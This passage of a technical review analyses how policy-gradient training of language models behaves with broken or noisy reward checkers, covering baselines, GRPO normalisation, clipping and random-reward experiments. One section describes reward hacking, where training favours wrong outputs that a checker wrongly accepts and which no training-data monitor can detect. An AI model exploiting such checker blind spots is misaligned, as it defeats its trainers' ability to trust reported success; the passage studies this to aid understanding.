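### A baseline that lags behind an outage

Many trainers use a running average of past rewards as the baseline. *Graph-attention-based Casual Discovery with Trust Region-navigated Clipping Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, combines a running average with a learned baseline and reports that the combination gave the highest average reward of the four arrangements it compared. A running average adjusts only gradually when the oracle breaks.

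Suppose that the average stands at 0.5 and that each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new reward. Then the simulator goes down and returns −1 for ten steps. The first sample has an advantage of −1.5 and the tenth −0.58, so the update makes every sampled design less likely, whatever its quality. After the tenth step the baseline is

−1 + 1.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ −0.48.

When the simulator starts working again, A, B and C have advantages of +1.48, +1.08 and +0.68, so every update makes the sampled design more likely. If the policy's average score is 0.5, updates keep reinforcing C, the worst design, for about twelve steps, until the baseline rises above C's score of 0.2.

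In plain REINFORCE, neither phase changes the expected update, because the baseline depends only on past rewards. The damage comes from noise, which is proportional to the squared advantage. Over the ten-step outage, the squared advantages add up to 10.4 with the running-average baseline and 10 with no baseline, so the running average doesn't reduce the noise from a short outage. It does reduce the noise from a long one, because the total never exceeds 11.8, whereas without a baseline it grows by 1 every step. With the natural policy gradient, the committal updates after the outage are more dangerous because they can trap the policy.

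A low baseline changes the average update if the samples don't come from the policy itself. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes an attempt to train a language model on samples deliberately skewed toward bad outputs, with the average reward of those samples as the baseline. Outputs that were bad but not the worst scored above this baseline, and the model quickly learned to produce them. A higher baseline, such as the average reward of the model's ordinary outputs, helped.

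Systems that generate outputs and train at the same time have another source of lag, because one batch can contain outputs from several older versions of the policy. *DORA* (2026) contrasts a baseline computed separately for each version with one pooled over all of them. If some versions' outputs were scored during an outage, the pooled baseline would be too low for the other versions.

### Rewards that hardly vary

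A checker that fails nearly every output leaves the policy with little to learn from, even if its few passes are correct. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the expected gradient for a single prompt. For rewards between −1 and 1,

length of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

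where L is the output's length in tokens and γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt on which every output is equally bad gives as little gradient as one the model has mastered.

The same happens under PPO. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

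The converse of the theorem does not hold, because rewards can vary widely without indicating which outputs are better. A coin-flip reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and random crashes can also produce a large standard deviation. A trainer who picks prompts by the spread of their rewards may therefore pick those on which the oracle is least reliable.

### What group normalisation does to a spurious pass

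GRPO counteracts this shrinking by dividing by the group's standard deviation. It does so whether the differences between rewards are real or not.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a pass is √(number of failures / number of passes). A lone pass in a group of eight therefore gets the +2.65 calculated in the background section, and each failure gets −0.38, even if the response passed without sound reasoning. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.875 and −0.125.

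Suppose the model can't solve a problem at all and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers. A perfect checker would fail all eight answers in the group, so there would be no update. With this checker, the group has a 1 − 0.99⁸ chance, or about 7.7%, of containing at least one spurious pass. A batch with 256 such problems would contain about 20 groups that reinforce a wrong answer. At the 33.6% false-positive rate of the language-model judge described in the background, 96% of the groups would contain at least one spurious pass.

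A single spurious pass in a group of eight outputs can move the model two-thirds as far as an even split of passes and failures would. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's total update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of its passing and failing outputs. That standard deviation is 0.33 for one pass in eight and 0.5 for an even split.

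The risk is greatest on hard problems, where real passes are rare. At a 1% false-positive rate, about half of the passes are false if the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and 91% are false if it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries.

If the checker rewards outputs at random, the errors average out and the policy drifts as it does under a constant reward, but if it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the updates accumulate and reinforce that kind of answer.

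Small extra rewards can have the same effect. Suppose eight outputs all fail, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for something incidental. Its advantage is again +2.65, because normalisation removes the scale. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and receive small additional rewards for prediction. Dividing by the standard deviation caused training to collapse, while only subtracting the mean was harmless.

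The reverse happens on problems that the model has nearly mastered. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how the few remaining failures receive increasingly large negative advantages as accuracy rises. If one of those failures is a false negative, meaning a correct answer marked wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. With a 1% false-negative rate, this happens in about 7.7% of the groups in which every answer is right.

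### Wrong verdicts and the sign of J

Write FP and FN for the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. A right output passes with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, and the difference between the two is J. The policy's average reward is therefore

FP + J × (true success rate).

In plain REINFORCE, the expected gradient is J times what a perfect checker would give. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses this to correct the rewards by subtracting FP and dividing by J. For the language-model judge, a pass would count as 1.32 and a failure as −0.67, which average 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones. The correction is equivalent to using a larger step size and a different baseline, so it amplifies the noise as much as the signal. In standard GRPO it would change nothing if J is positive and the error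 rates are the same for the whole group, because normalisation cancels both the subtraction and the division.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do under GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model's output is wrong. The chance of a pass is q = 1 − FN − Jp, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages are

right output: (1 − FN − q) / σ = Jp / σ

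wrong output: (FP − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ.

They differ by J/σ. In a model with one logit for "wrong", the average update changes that logit by −α × p(1 − p) × J/σ, where α is the step size. The softmax turns a small change in the logit into a change in probability that is p(1 − p) times as large. Together this gives

dp/dt = −α × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

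- If J is above zero, the probability of a wrong output falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, the average update is zero.
- If J is below zero, the probability of a wrong output rises toward 1.

When J is zero, the policy still wanders at random, because the individual updates are not zero.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also models the two error rates and lets them vary from prompt to prompt. It derives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true success rate, and a policy that maximises this bound succeeds at least as often as the old one.

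### How quickly wrong answers disappear

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors slow training down but don't change where it ends. The slowdown depends on the kind of error. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, σ stays above zero as p shrinks, and

p ≈ √(FN(1 − FN)) / (αJt).

If it never does, σ shrinks along with p, normalisation magnifies the few remaining failures, and

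p ≈ 4 / (α²Jt²).

When J is negative, the probability of a right answer shrinks like 1/t.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, which holds near p = 0.5, but their equation implies that the gap grows afterwards. If both error rates are 25%, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 1% takes about five times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and cutting them to 0.1% takes about 14 times as many.

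Those figures assume very large groups. In a group of eight, the advantage of a lone failure can't go below −2.65, however rare failures are. In this report's own derivation for groups of eight, p shrinks like 1/t even with a perfect checker, and the slowdown from the 25% error rates levels off at a factor of about 2.6.

The rates at the end of training are also a poor guide to its early speed. A checker whose only errors are rejecting 70% of right answers has J = 0.3, as does one whose only errors are accepting 70% of wrong answers. The final decay is faster with the second checker because it has no false negatives. But for a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, the same calculation for groups of eight shows learning about 25% faster with the first. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the run with only false negatives finished slightly ahead. They cite this as support for their decay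 rates, although those rates favour the other checker.

### One right answer crowds out the others

A problem may have several right answers, or several methods that lead to one. Rad and colleagues give each its own logit and follow its share y of the total probability of right answers. When J is positive,

dy/dt is proportional to y × (y − Σy²),

where the sum runs over all right answers. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Σy² is 0.38, so the first answer gains and the other two lose. The order never changes, and the answer that was most common at the start ends up with everything, unless there is a tie.

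All correct answers have the same average advantage, but the model samples common ones more often, so their logits grow faster regardless of quality. Wrong answers become more equal in probability, because the most common one is penalized the most.

When J is negative, right and wrong answers switch roles, and the most common wrong answer crowds out the other wrong ones. Entropy therefore collapses whether J is positive or negative.

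The crowding-out depends on the form of the update. Under the natural policy gradient, the shares among right answers don't change on average.

### What the theory of J assumes

The equations describe the average update, assuming small steps, fresh samples from the current policy and no KL penalty. Clipping doesn't matter as long as the steps are small compared with the clipping limits. The equations also give each prompt its own logits, whereas a real network shares parameters across prompts. The model must produce a right answer at least occasionally, because if p starts at 1, the equation keeps it there.

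The strongest assumption is that the checker errs at random with fixed rates. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a checker that accepts every right answer but also always accepts certain wrong ones, which they call hacks. J is then the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. This share can't be negative, so the rule above would predict success.

Their simplest example has three possible outputs: a correct one, a hack and one that the checker rejects. The first two earn 1 and the third earns 0. Under the average plain REINFORCE update,

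d/dt log(p_hack / p_correct) = p_rejected × (p_hack − p_correct).

Training raises the probability of the more common accepted output relative to the other. The same crowding-out occurs among right answers, and it occurs here because the checker scores the hack as correct. Suppose the correct output starts at 20%, the hack at 30% and the rejected output at 50%. J is 0.625. At first both accepted outputs become more likely as the rejected one becomes less likely, so accuracy rises. Later the hack displaces the correct output and accuracy falls toward zero. The reward rises throughout.

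In a neural network, a hack can become more likely during training even if it starts out rarer than the correct answer. Moya and colleagues show that this happens when the parameter changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks strongly enough. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Those figures imply J had fallen to about 0.006 by the end of training without ever becoming negative.

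The false-positive rate in this setting depends on which wrong answers the policy currently prefers, so it can change during training, and measuring J beforehand isn't enough to predict the outcome. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no monitor that relies only on this data can detect the hacks. Finding them requires checking a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

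## Experiments on small simulated problems

Much of the theory describes average updates, very small steps or infinitely long training. Experiments on small simulated problems show what happens in runs of ordinary length. The researcher also knows the true reward of every action in these problems, and so can tell for certain whether a policy has settled on a bad one.

### Bidding next to a cliff

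*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) trained programs to bid for advertising space. Each episode has five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid immediately, but the program receives the value of its wins only at the end of the episode.

Suppose each win is worth 10, as in an example state from the paper. A bid of 9 earns 1 and a bid of 6 earns 4, but a bid of 4.9 loses and earns nothing. Five wins at just over 5 earn close to the maximum of 25. Training that correctly lowers the winning bids therefore moves them closer to the point where they lose, and one update that is too large can push them past it. A program that loses all five auctions correctly scores 0, but a simulator that crashed and recorded 0 would cause the same update.

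The policy drew its bids from a normal distribution, and a small neural network set the mean and standard deviation. The mean bid started at 10 and the standard deviation at 0.5, so the program won almost every auction at first. Each epoch had 50 episodes and one update, and each setting ran for 500 epochs with three random seeds.

Kumar and colleagues compared an actor-critic method to REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline. The actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and computes each advantage from the immediate reward and the critic's estimates. They counted a run as collapsed if its mean reward reached 5 in some epoch but averaged less than 1 over the last 100 epochs.

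| Method | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | 10⁻⁷ | All improved briefly, then collapsed early |
| | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at a low reward |
| | 10⁻⁵ | None reached a mean reward of 1 |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | All improved slowly and none collapsed |
| | 10⁻⁸ | All improved substantially, then collapsed |
| | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed early |

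The slowest actor-critic runs may simply not have reached the edge within 500 epochs.

### Why a batch of zeros is a dead end

If REINFORCE has no baseline and every reward in a batch is zero, the update is zero and the policy doesn't change. Learning resumes only when a batch happens to include a winning bid. If the mean bid has fallen to 3 and the standard deviation is still 0.5, a batch of 250 bids includes a winning one about once every 126 epochs. With a mean of 2, this happens about once every four million epochs.

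If losing scored −1 instead of 0, the policy would keep moving. For a normal distribution, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (bid − mean) / variance. If the mean is 3 and the bids in one batch average 3.03, a reward of −1 for each gives an average gradient of −0.12, which lowers the mean. If the bids average 2.97, the gradient is +0.12 and the mean rises. The two cases are equally likely, and neither depends on where the winning bids are. The mean could still drift above 5 by chance, which it can't do with a reward of zero.

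A learned baseline doesn't guarantee recovery either, because the non-zero updates it can produce from a batch of zeros have no consistent direction.

### Remedies that worked for REINFORCE but not always for actor-critic

Kumar and colleagues first limited the size of each update by dividing the step size by the length of the gradient, so that the parameters never moved further than a set distance √ε. In the output layer, they also replaced ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, with the smoother function softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which approaches zero gradually.

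The table gives run counts across all the step sizes tested, with ReLU hidden layers. "Sustained" means only that the mean reward was at least 5 over the last 100 epochs. In the remaining runs, the reward stayed low. The counts can't be used to rank the remedies because step sizes and run lengths differ between rows.

| Training | REINFORCE (18 runs) | Actor-critic (9 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0 sustained, 10 collapsed | 3 sustained, 6 collapsed |
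| Limited update size | 18 sustained | 6 sustained, 2 collapsed |
| Softplus output | 15 sustained, 0 collapsed | 3 sustained, 0 collapsed |
| Both | 17 sustained, 0 collapsed | 4 sustained, 5 collapsed |

A ReLU output passes no gradient when its input is negative, so the network couldn't recover even if informative rewards returned. Softplus avoids this problem. Some collapses in runs without a remedy may come partly from the network rather than the reward. But the ReLU output can't be the whole explanation, because softplus runs also collapsed at higher learning rates. In 1,000-epoch tests, all three actor-critic runs collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and two of the three REINFORCE runs without a baseline collapsed at 10⁻⁴.

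Limiting the update size by dividing the gradient by its norm could backfire with a broken oracle that always returns −1. The gradient from such a batch is pure noise, but the division would turn it into a full-sized step.

The baseline made no difference to the outcomes in the first table, but with softplus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it greatly reduced the sudden drops in reward that REINFORCE had without it. While the policy still wins some auctions, a positive baseline gives losing bids a negative advantage, which pushes the policy away from the region where it wins none. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proves a related result for a finite set of actions with fixed rewards. If the baseline is the policy's true expected reward, eventually every sample raises the probability of the best action. Without a baseline, the policy still converges to the best action, but samples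 of worse actions with positive rewards continue to lower that action's probability from time to time.

The starting point mattered even more. When Kumar and colleagues used a standard random initialisation instead of setting the first bids to about 10, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs earned zero in every epoch. A good starting point gives the policy access to informative rewards, but as the first table shows, it doesn't ensure that the policy keeps receiving them.

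### A critic with the order reversed

To see why actor-critic kept failing, Kumar and colleagues repeated one run that had collapsed and examined its critic after 225 updates. They chose a state in which the program had won one auction and had two left, and used simulation to calculate each bid's true value under the current policy. A losing bid was worth about 10, the value of the earlier win. A bid just over 5 was worth about 15, because it added a second win worth 10 for a price of 5.

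The critic's estimates implied a value of about 0 for a losing bid and −5 for a bid just over 5. The critic predicted almost no future reward in either case, so winning appeared to bring only the cost of the bid. Each update therefore favoured losing bids, and smaller updates would only have moved the policy in the wrong direction more slowly.

This diagnosis covers only one state in one run. In the same calculation, the final auction added only about 0.013 to the expected reward after a loss, so the policy was already losing nearly every time in that state. The critic's error may have started the collapse, or the critic may have learned to predict zero because most episodes already earned nothing.

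### Starting from near-certainty

Once a policy almost always picks a bad action, even a working reward signal may not correct it. Garg and colleagues tested this with three actions whose average rewards were 0, 0 and 1. They started the logits at 10, 0 and 0, which gives the first action a probability of 99.99% and the best action 0.0045%. In a run of 1,000 steps, the learner has about a 1 in 22 chance of ever trying the best action.

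Neither REINFORCE nor the exact expected gradient learned anything in that time. At the largest step size tested, the exact gradient added about 0.1 to the best action's logit over the whole run, compared with a gap of 10.

Garg and colleagues' alternative estimator did learn, because it omits the factor 1 − π(a), about 0.00009 here, by which REINFORCE scales each change to the sampled action's logit. The rewards contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.5 and a correct baseline, that noise alone would typically move the favoured logit by about 16 over 1,000 steps under the alternative estimator if the logit moved freely, but by only about 0.001 under REINFORCE. The noise can therefore move the policy out of the corner under the alternative estimator. Once the policy starts sampling the best action, the difference in rewards moves it towards that action.

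When Garg and colleagues removed the noise from the rewards, no method escaped. The noise, which usually slows learning, had therefore made escape possible. An oracle that always returns the same value provides no such noise, so the alternative estimator also stops learning once the baseline reaches that value.

A wrong baseline can move the policy even when the rewards have no noise. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, starting the learned baseline at +4 greatly helped the alternative estimator escape. Starting it at −4 made the estimator perform worse than REINFORCE, even when the policy began with equal probabilities for all actions. An outage scored as −1 could produce both effects in turn, since a learned baseline is too high when the outage starts and too low when it ends.

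A similar mismatch helped when the task changed. Garg and colleagues trained actor-critic programs to drive a car out of a valley and swapped the left and right controls halfway through. With the step sizes that had worked best before the swap, programs using the usual estimator never recovered, but those using the alternative did. The entropy of the policies trained with the alternative jumped just after the swap, when the critic's old estimates were too optimistic. The alternative's advantage was smaller on a second control task and in a test with neural networks.

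### Several decisions in a row

A bandit, a problem with a single repeated choice, doesn't require several correct decisions in sequence. Garg and colleagues also tested REINFORCE on a row of five positions, where the program starts in the middle and earns a reward only by leaving at the right-hand end. If it initially chooses "left" 95% of the time at every position, it leaves on the right about once in 8,100 episodes, and each run had only 100 episodes.

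Adding random noise to the gradient had helped REINFORCE escape in the three-action problem, but it barely helped here. The alternative estimator with a learned baseline did much better, but it did worse than REINFORCE on a harder version of the row with three "left" actions and one "right" action at each position, because a policy that gives each action equal probability nearly always goes left there.

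Chung and colleagues found in a bandit problem that a low baseline makes a policy commit too early. They then checked whether the same happens in longer tasks, using an agent that had to cross a grid of four rooms. Two rooms next to the start contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. As in the bandit experiment, they used the natural policy gradient and pairs of baselines with equal gradient variance.

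Entropy fell faster with lower baselines. When the baseline was 1 below its minimum-variance value, the policy became stuck without reaching any goal, and its return was 0. Higher baselines gave higher returns, although those policies didn't fully converge to the best route either.

Plain REINFORCE with fixed baselines showed the same pattern in the four rooms, although these baselines differed in variance. With a baseline of −1, even an episode that reaches no goal has a positive advantage. All ten plotted runs with a baseline of +1 reached an optimal policy, while those with −1 were more erratic and some drifted toward the worst goal.

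The results for ordinary policy gradients are mixed, though. When Chung and colleagues used exact action values and baselines with equal variance in the four-rooms environment, shifting the baseline up or down made little difference. When they scaled the shifts to match the size of the advantages, the higher baselines again kept entropy higher, but this time they lowered the returns. They write that they don't fully understand why the two gradient methods differ.

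*Structure Matters* (2024) reports that an ordinary policy gradient performed well in some simpler environments, but reached a near-optimal policy in only about 80% of 2,000 runs on a task with highly variable rewards in some states.

### From separate logits to shared networks

A policy can get stuck even without sampling noise. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) followed the exact gradient from a policy that gave the best of three actions a 1% probability and a worse one 94%. The policy took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. Near such a corner, where a suboptimal action has most of the probability, even worse actions pull the average reward below the favourite's, which gives the favourite a positive advantage. Because the gradient scales each logit's growth by its action's probability, the favourite's logit grows with almost no reduction, while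 the best action's logit grows very slowly.

Mei and Osband reduce the weight of updates from rare actions with negative advantages. They tested the method on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then switched to correct rewards for 10,000 steps. The longer the initial training lasted, the more errors REINFORCE made at the end. The modified method ended with about the same error rate regardless of how long the initial training lasted.

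A language model can get stuck for the same reason. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers models that can succeed, fall back on a safe response or make an error. It proves that as the probability p of any one of these outcomes approaches 1, the length of the expected gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p. A model that almost always produces the same outcome therefore gets little learning signal, but the time it needs to recover also depends on its step size and on how its parameters link different outputs.

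A remedy can even do harm when situations share parameters. In an example from Mei and Osband, one parameter sets the probability of the same action in two equally common situations. The action earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, and not taking it earns 0. The ordinary gradient correctly lowers the probability to zero. If the update ignores all negative advantages, the probability settles at 1/11, and the average reward is about −4.

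Experiments on small simulated problems give good evidence about causes, because researchers can remove the reward noise or change the baseline while holding the gradient's variance fixed. But researchers can't use them to predict how large an effect will be in a language model.

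## Experiments on language models given random rewards

Several research groups have trained language models with coin-flip rewards, where each output earns 1 or 0 with equal probability regardless of its content. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. If training still moves models in the same direction across runs, the algorithm must be the cause. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues therefore use coin-flip rewards as a diagnostic test, since a method that follows the true gradient should leave accuracy unchanged when averaged over random seeds.

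The test is limited because noise alone can still shift entropy or accuracy over a long run, as in the random walk under a constant reward.

### How clipping works

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of outputs. By the second update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the outputs, so these methods weight each token by the ratio

r = π_new(token) / π_old(token).

With an advantage A, the token contributes

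min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

to the objective, where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. Both ε values are commonly 0.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and its advantage is +1, the updates raise its probability until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that, clip-high holds its contribution at 1.2, so its gradient is zero. If updates from other tokens have instead pushed its probability down to 0.07, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient remains and can raise the probability again.

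If the advantage is −1, the updates lower the probability until it reaches 0.08, where the gradient becomes zero (clip-low). If the probability has risen above 0.12, the gradient still pushes it back down.

Under coin-flip rewards, positive and negative advantages would normally cancel on average, but clipping prevents this once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled. If the probability has risen past the upper limit, a positive advantage has no effect but a negative one still does, so the average push is downward. If it has fallen past the lower limit, the average push is upward. Clipping does nothing on the first update from each batch because the probabilities haven't changed yet. Plain REINFORCE uses each batch only once, so it doesn't have this bias.

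The effect on entropy depends on which tokens reach the limits. Language models give most of the tokens they write a probability near 1. A probability of 0.95 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.14, and it can fall by 20% only if the total probability of the other tokens grows from 0.05 to 0.24. Clipping therefore acts mostly on rare tokens. Clip-high lowers entropy by stopping them from becoming more likely, and clip-low raises it by stopping them from becoming rarer.

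### When the direction holds

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this effect for a softmax policy with separate logits at each position in the text. When the advantages are random and symmetric around zero, the first-order change in entropy is

μνηd × [P_low × (E[Q] − E[Q | low]) − P_high × (E[Q] − E[Q | high])].

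Here η is the step size, ν is the probability that an advantage is positive, μ is the average size of a positive advantage, and d measures how often the model reaches this position. P_low and P_high are the probabilities that a token drawn from the current policy is below the lower limit or above the upper one, and the conditional averages cover only those tokens. Q is defined for each token a as

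Q(a) = π(a) × (log π(a) + H).

Q is negative for tokens whose probability is below e^(−H) and positive for those above it, and its average over the policy is never negative. So if all the clipped tokens are rare, both differences in the formula are positive, which means that clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The average of Q is 0.22. If the second token is above the upper limit, its Q of −0.15 gives a difference of 0.36, so clip-high lowers entropy. If instead the most likely token is above the limit, because its probability has risen from 0.74 to 0.90 since the model wrote the output, its Q of 0.26 gives a difference of −0.04, so clip-high raises entropy slightly.

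Park and colleagues prove that, for a single update from a single sampled token, the usual direction holds if one token has nearly all the probability. With a small step size and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof requires that token to have a probability of about 98.7%. Before Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 99%. After 360 training steps, 86% did. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the share on the same problems was 50%.

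The proof therefore doesn't cover many positions, but its condition is sufficient rather than necessary. In an earlier version of the paper, Park and colleagues estimated both differences while training a Qwen model and a Llama model on random rewards, and the estimates were always positive.

### Entropy under different clipping limits

To test the formula, Park and colleagues trained small models with GRPO on GSM8K problems, but set the reward for each answer by a fair coin flip instead of by whether it was correct. They used groups of eight outputs and 16 updates per batch, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and didn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

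| Clipping limits | Entropy during training |
|---|---|
| ε_low = ε_high = 0.2 | Falls |
| Smaller ε_low | Higher than with equal limits, and can stay level |
| Larger ε_low or smaller ε_high | Lower than with equal limits |
| ε_low = 0.2, no upper limit | Rises |

With equal limits, entropy also fell in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. It fell in the Qwen model when the coin came up 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and when rewards came from a normal distribution. The two limits still had opposite effects with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001.

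Clip-high has the larger effect when both limits are 0.2. This may be because a token's log-probability needs to rise by only 0.18 to reach the upper limit but must fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one.

Park and colleagues also tested the effect in a single update. They copied a partly trained model and its optimiser state, then gave every copy the same batch with real rewards, varying only which limits were active. Clip-high lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and clip-low raised it by about 0.0006. This is useful evidence because the formula assumes separate logits and a simple gradient step, whereas the copies had shared parameters and used the AdamW optimiser.

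Whether entropy rises or falls depends on what the model learned before training on random rewards. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with random initial weights, whose next-token probabilities were almost equal. Clipping almost never occurred at limits of 0.2, so they tightened the limits to 0.02. Even then, entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data.

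When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit, entropy rose with coin-flip rewards but still fell with real rewards. A fall in entropy with real rewards can therefore come from the reward, clipping or both.

### Can random rewards improve accuracy?

The dispute began with *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report these figures in their survey and add that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or became worse. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

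Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. The upper limit lets a token with a probability of 0.8 gain up to 0.16, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Training would then reinforce habits the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of code, which often leads to right answers. However, the lower limit restricts losses in the same proportion, so the 0.8 token can also lose 0.16. This explanation holds only if the upper limit has more influence than the lower one, as it did in Park and colleagues' runs.

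Other researchers suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards might therefore simply make the model more likely to reproduce memorised answers.

Oertell and colleagues compared RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO on the MATH dataset, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO follows an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. REBEL uses regression to fit the policy to differences in reward, which approximates the natural policy gradient. With both of these algorithms, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and improved under correct ones. PPO and GRPO could raise or lower accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO, for example, improved the model with one random seed and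 made it worse with another.

Oertell and colleagues also replaced the language model with a two-armed bandit whose arms had equal average rewards. Plain REINFORCE favoured neither arm on average, while GRPO favoured the arm that was more likely at the start. They attribute such results to heuristics in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalisation. Clipping is the more likely cause when rewards are fair coin flips, because normalisation alone can't then create an average bias. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a group reverses all the advantages, and the swapped group is just as likely as the original.

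In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards set by coin flips, using groups of 16 outputs and no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it, so the gains don't require clipping. Clipping lowered entropy, but Chen and colleagues concluded that it provides no useful learning signal.

They support this conclusion with a calculation. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, and with their settings the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This comparison is weak evidence, much weaker than the runs without clipping, because the unclipped part averages to zero over many coin flips, whereas the correction may keep pushing in the same direction. If a consistent push is 1/17 the size of the random noise in each update, its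 total exceeds the typical total of the noise after about 290 updates.

Accuracy often rose in those runs, which is hard to reconcile with the flat results for RLOO. Without clipping, GRPO with coin-flip rewards should have little systematic effect on the model. The two sets of experiments used different training problems, and a model's accuracy can also depend on the prompt format, so the results don't isolate one cause.

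### Gains in other models

Chen and colleagues also saw gains in models outside the Qwen-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, improved on MATH-500. Both it and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, made steady early gains when trained on old AIME competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no clear progress on those problems, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match the 7B model's gains on the easier data.

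Chen and colleagues argue that a model benefits if it is already strong on the training problems. The results for the 1.5B model suggest that contamination alone isn't enough to produce gains. The experiments don't show that gains occur without contamination, since Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama base model and the distilled model's teacher.

To explain why strong models benefit, they calculate how much advantage correct outputs lose when coin flips replace correct rewards. They measure advantages here as rewards minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If n of the G outputs in a group are correct, the average loss is

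n(G − n) / G.

When n of the G outputs in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct outputs by an average of n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 if eight outputs are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance of the loss shrinks in the same way, which fits the smoother accuracy curves of strong models. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that correct outputs would receive from a perfect checker, so with random rewards their average advantage is zero however strong the model is. The calculation explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

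Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. They recommend that researchers test more than one model family and include a run with random rewards for comparison. An improvement on a benchmark older than the model isn't enough to show that the reward was informative.

### Entropy without clipping

Chen and colleagues also calculated how entropy changes under coin flips when there is no clipping. The covariance rule for entropy is a first-order formula and predicts no change on average. Their second-order result is

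expected change in H ≈ −η² × Φ(π) × (1 − 2^(1−G)) / G,

where η is the step size, G is the group size and Φ depends on how unequal the action probabilities are. For two actions with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) × log(β / (1 − β)).

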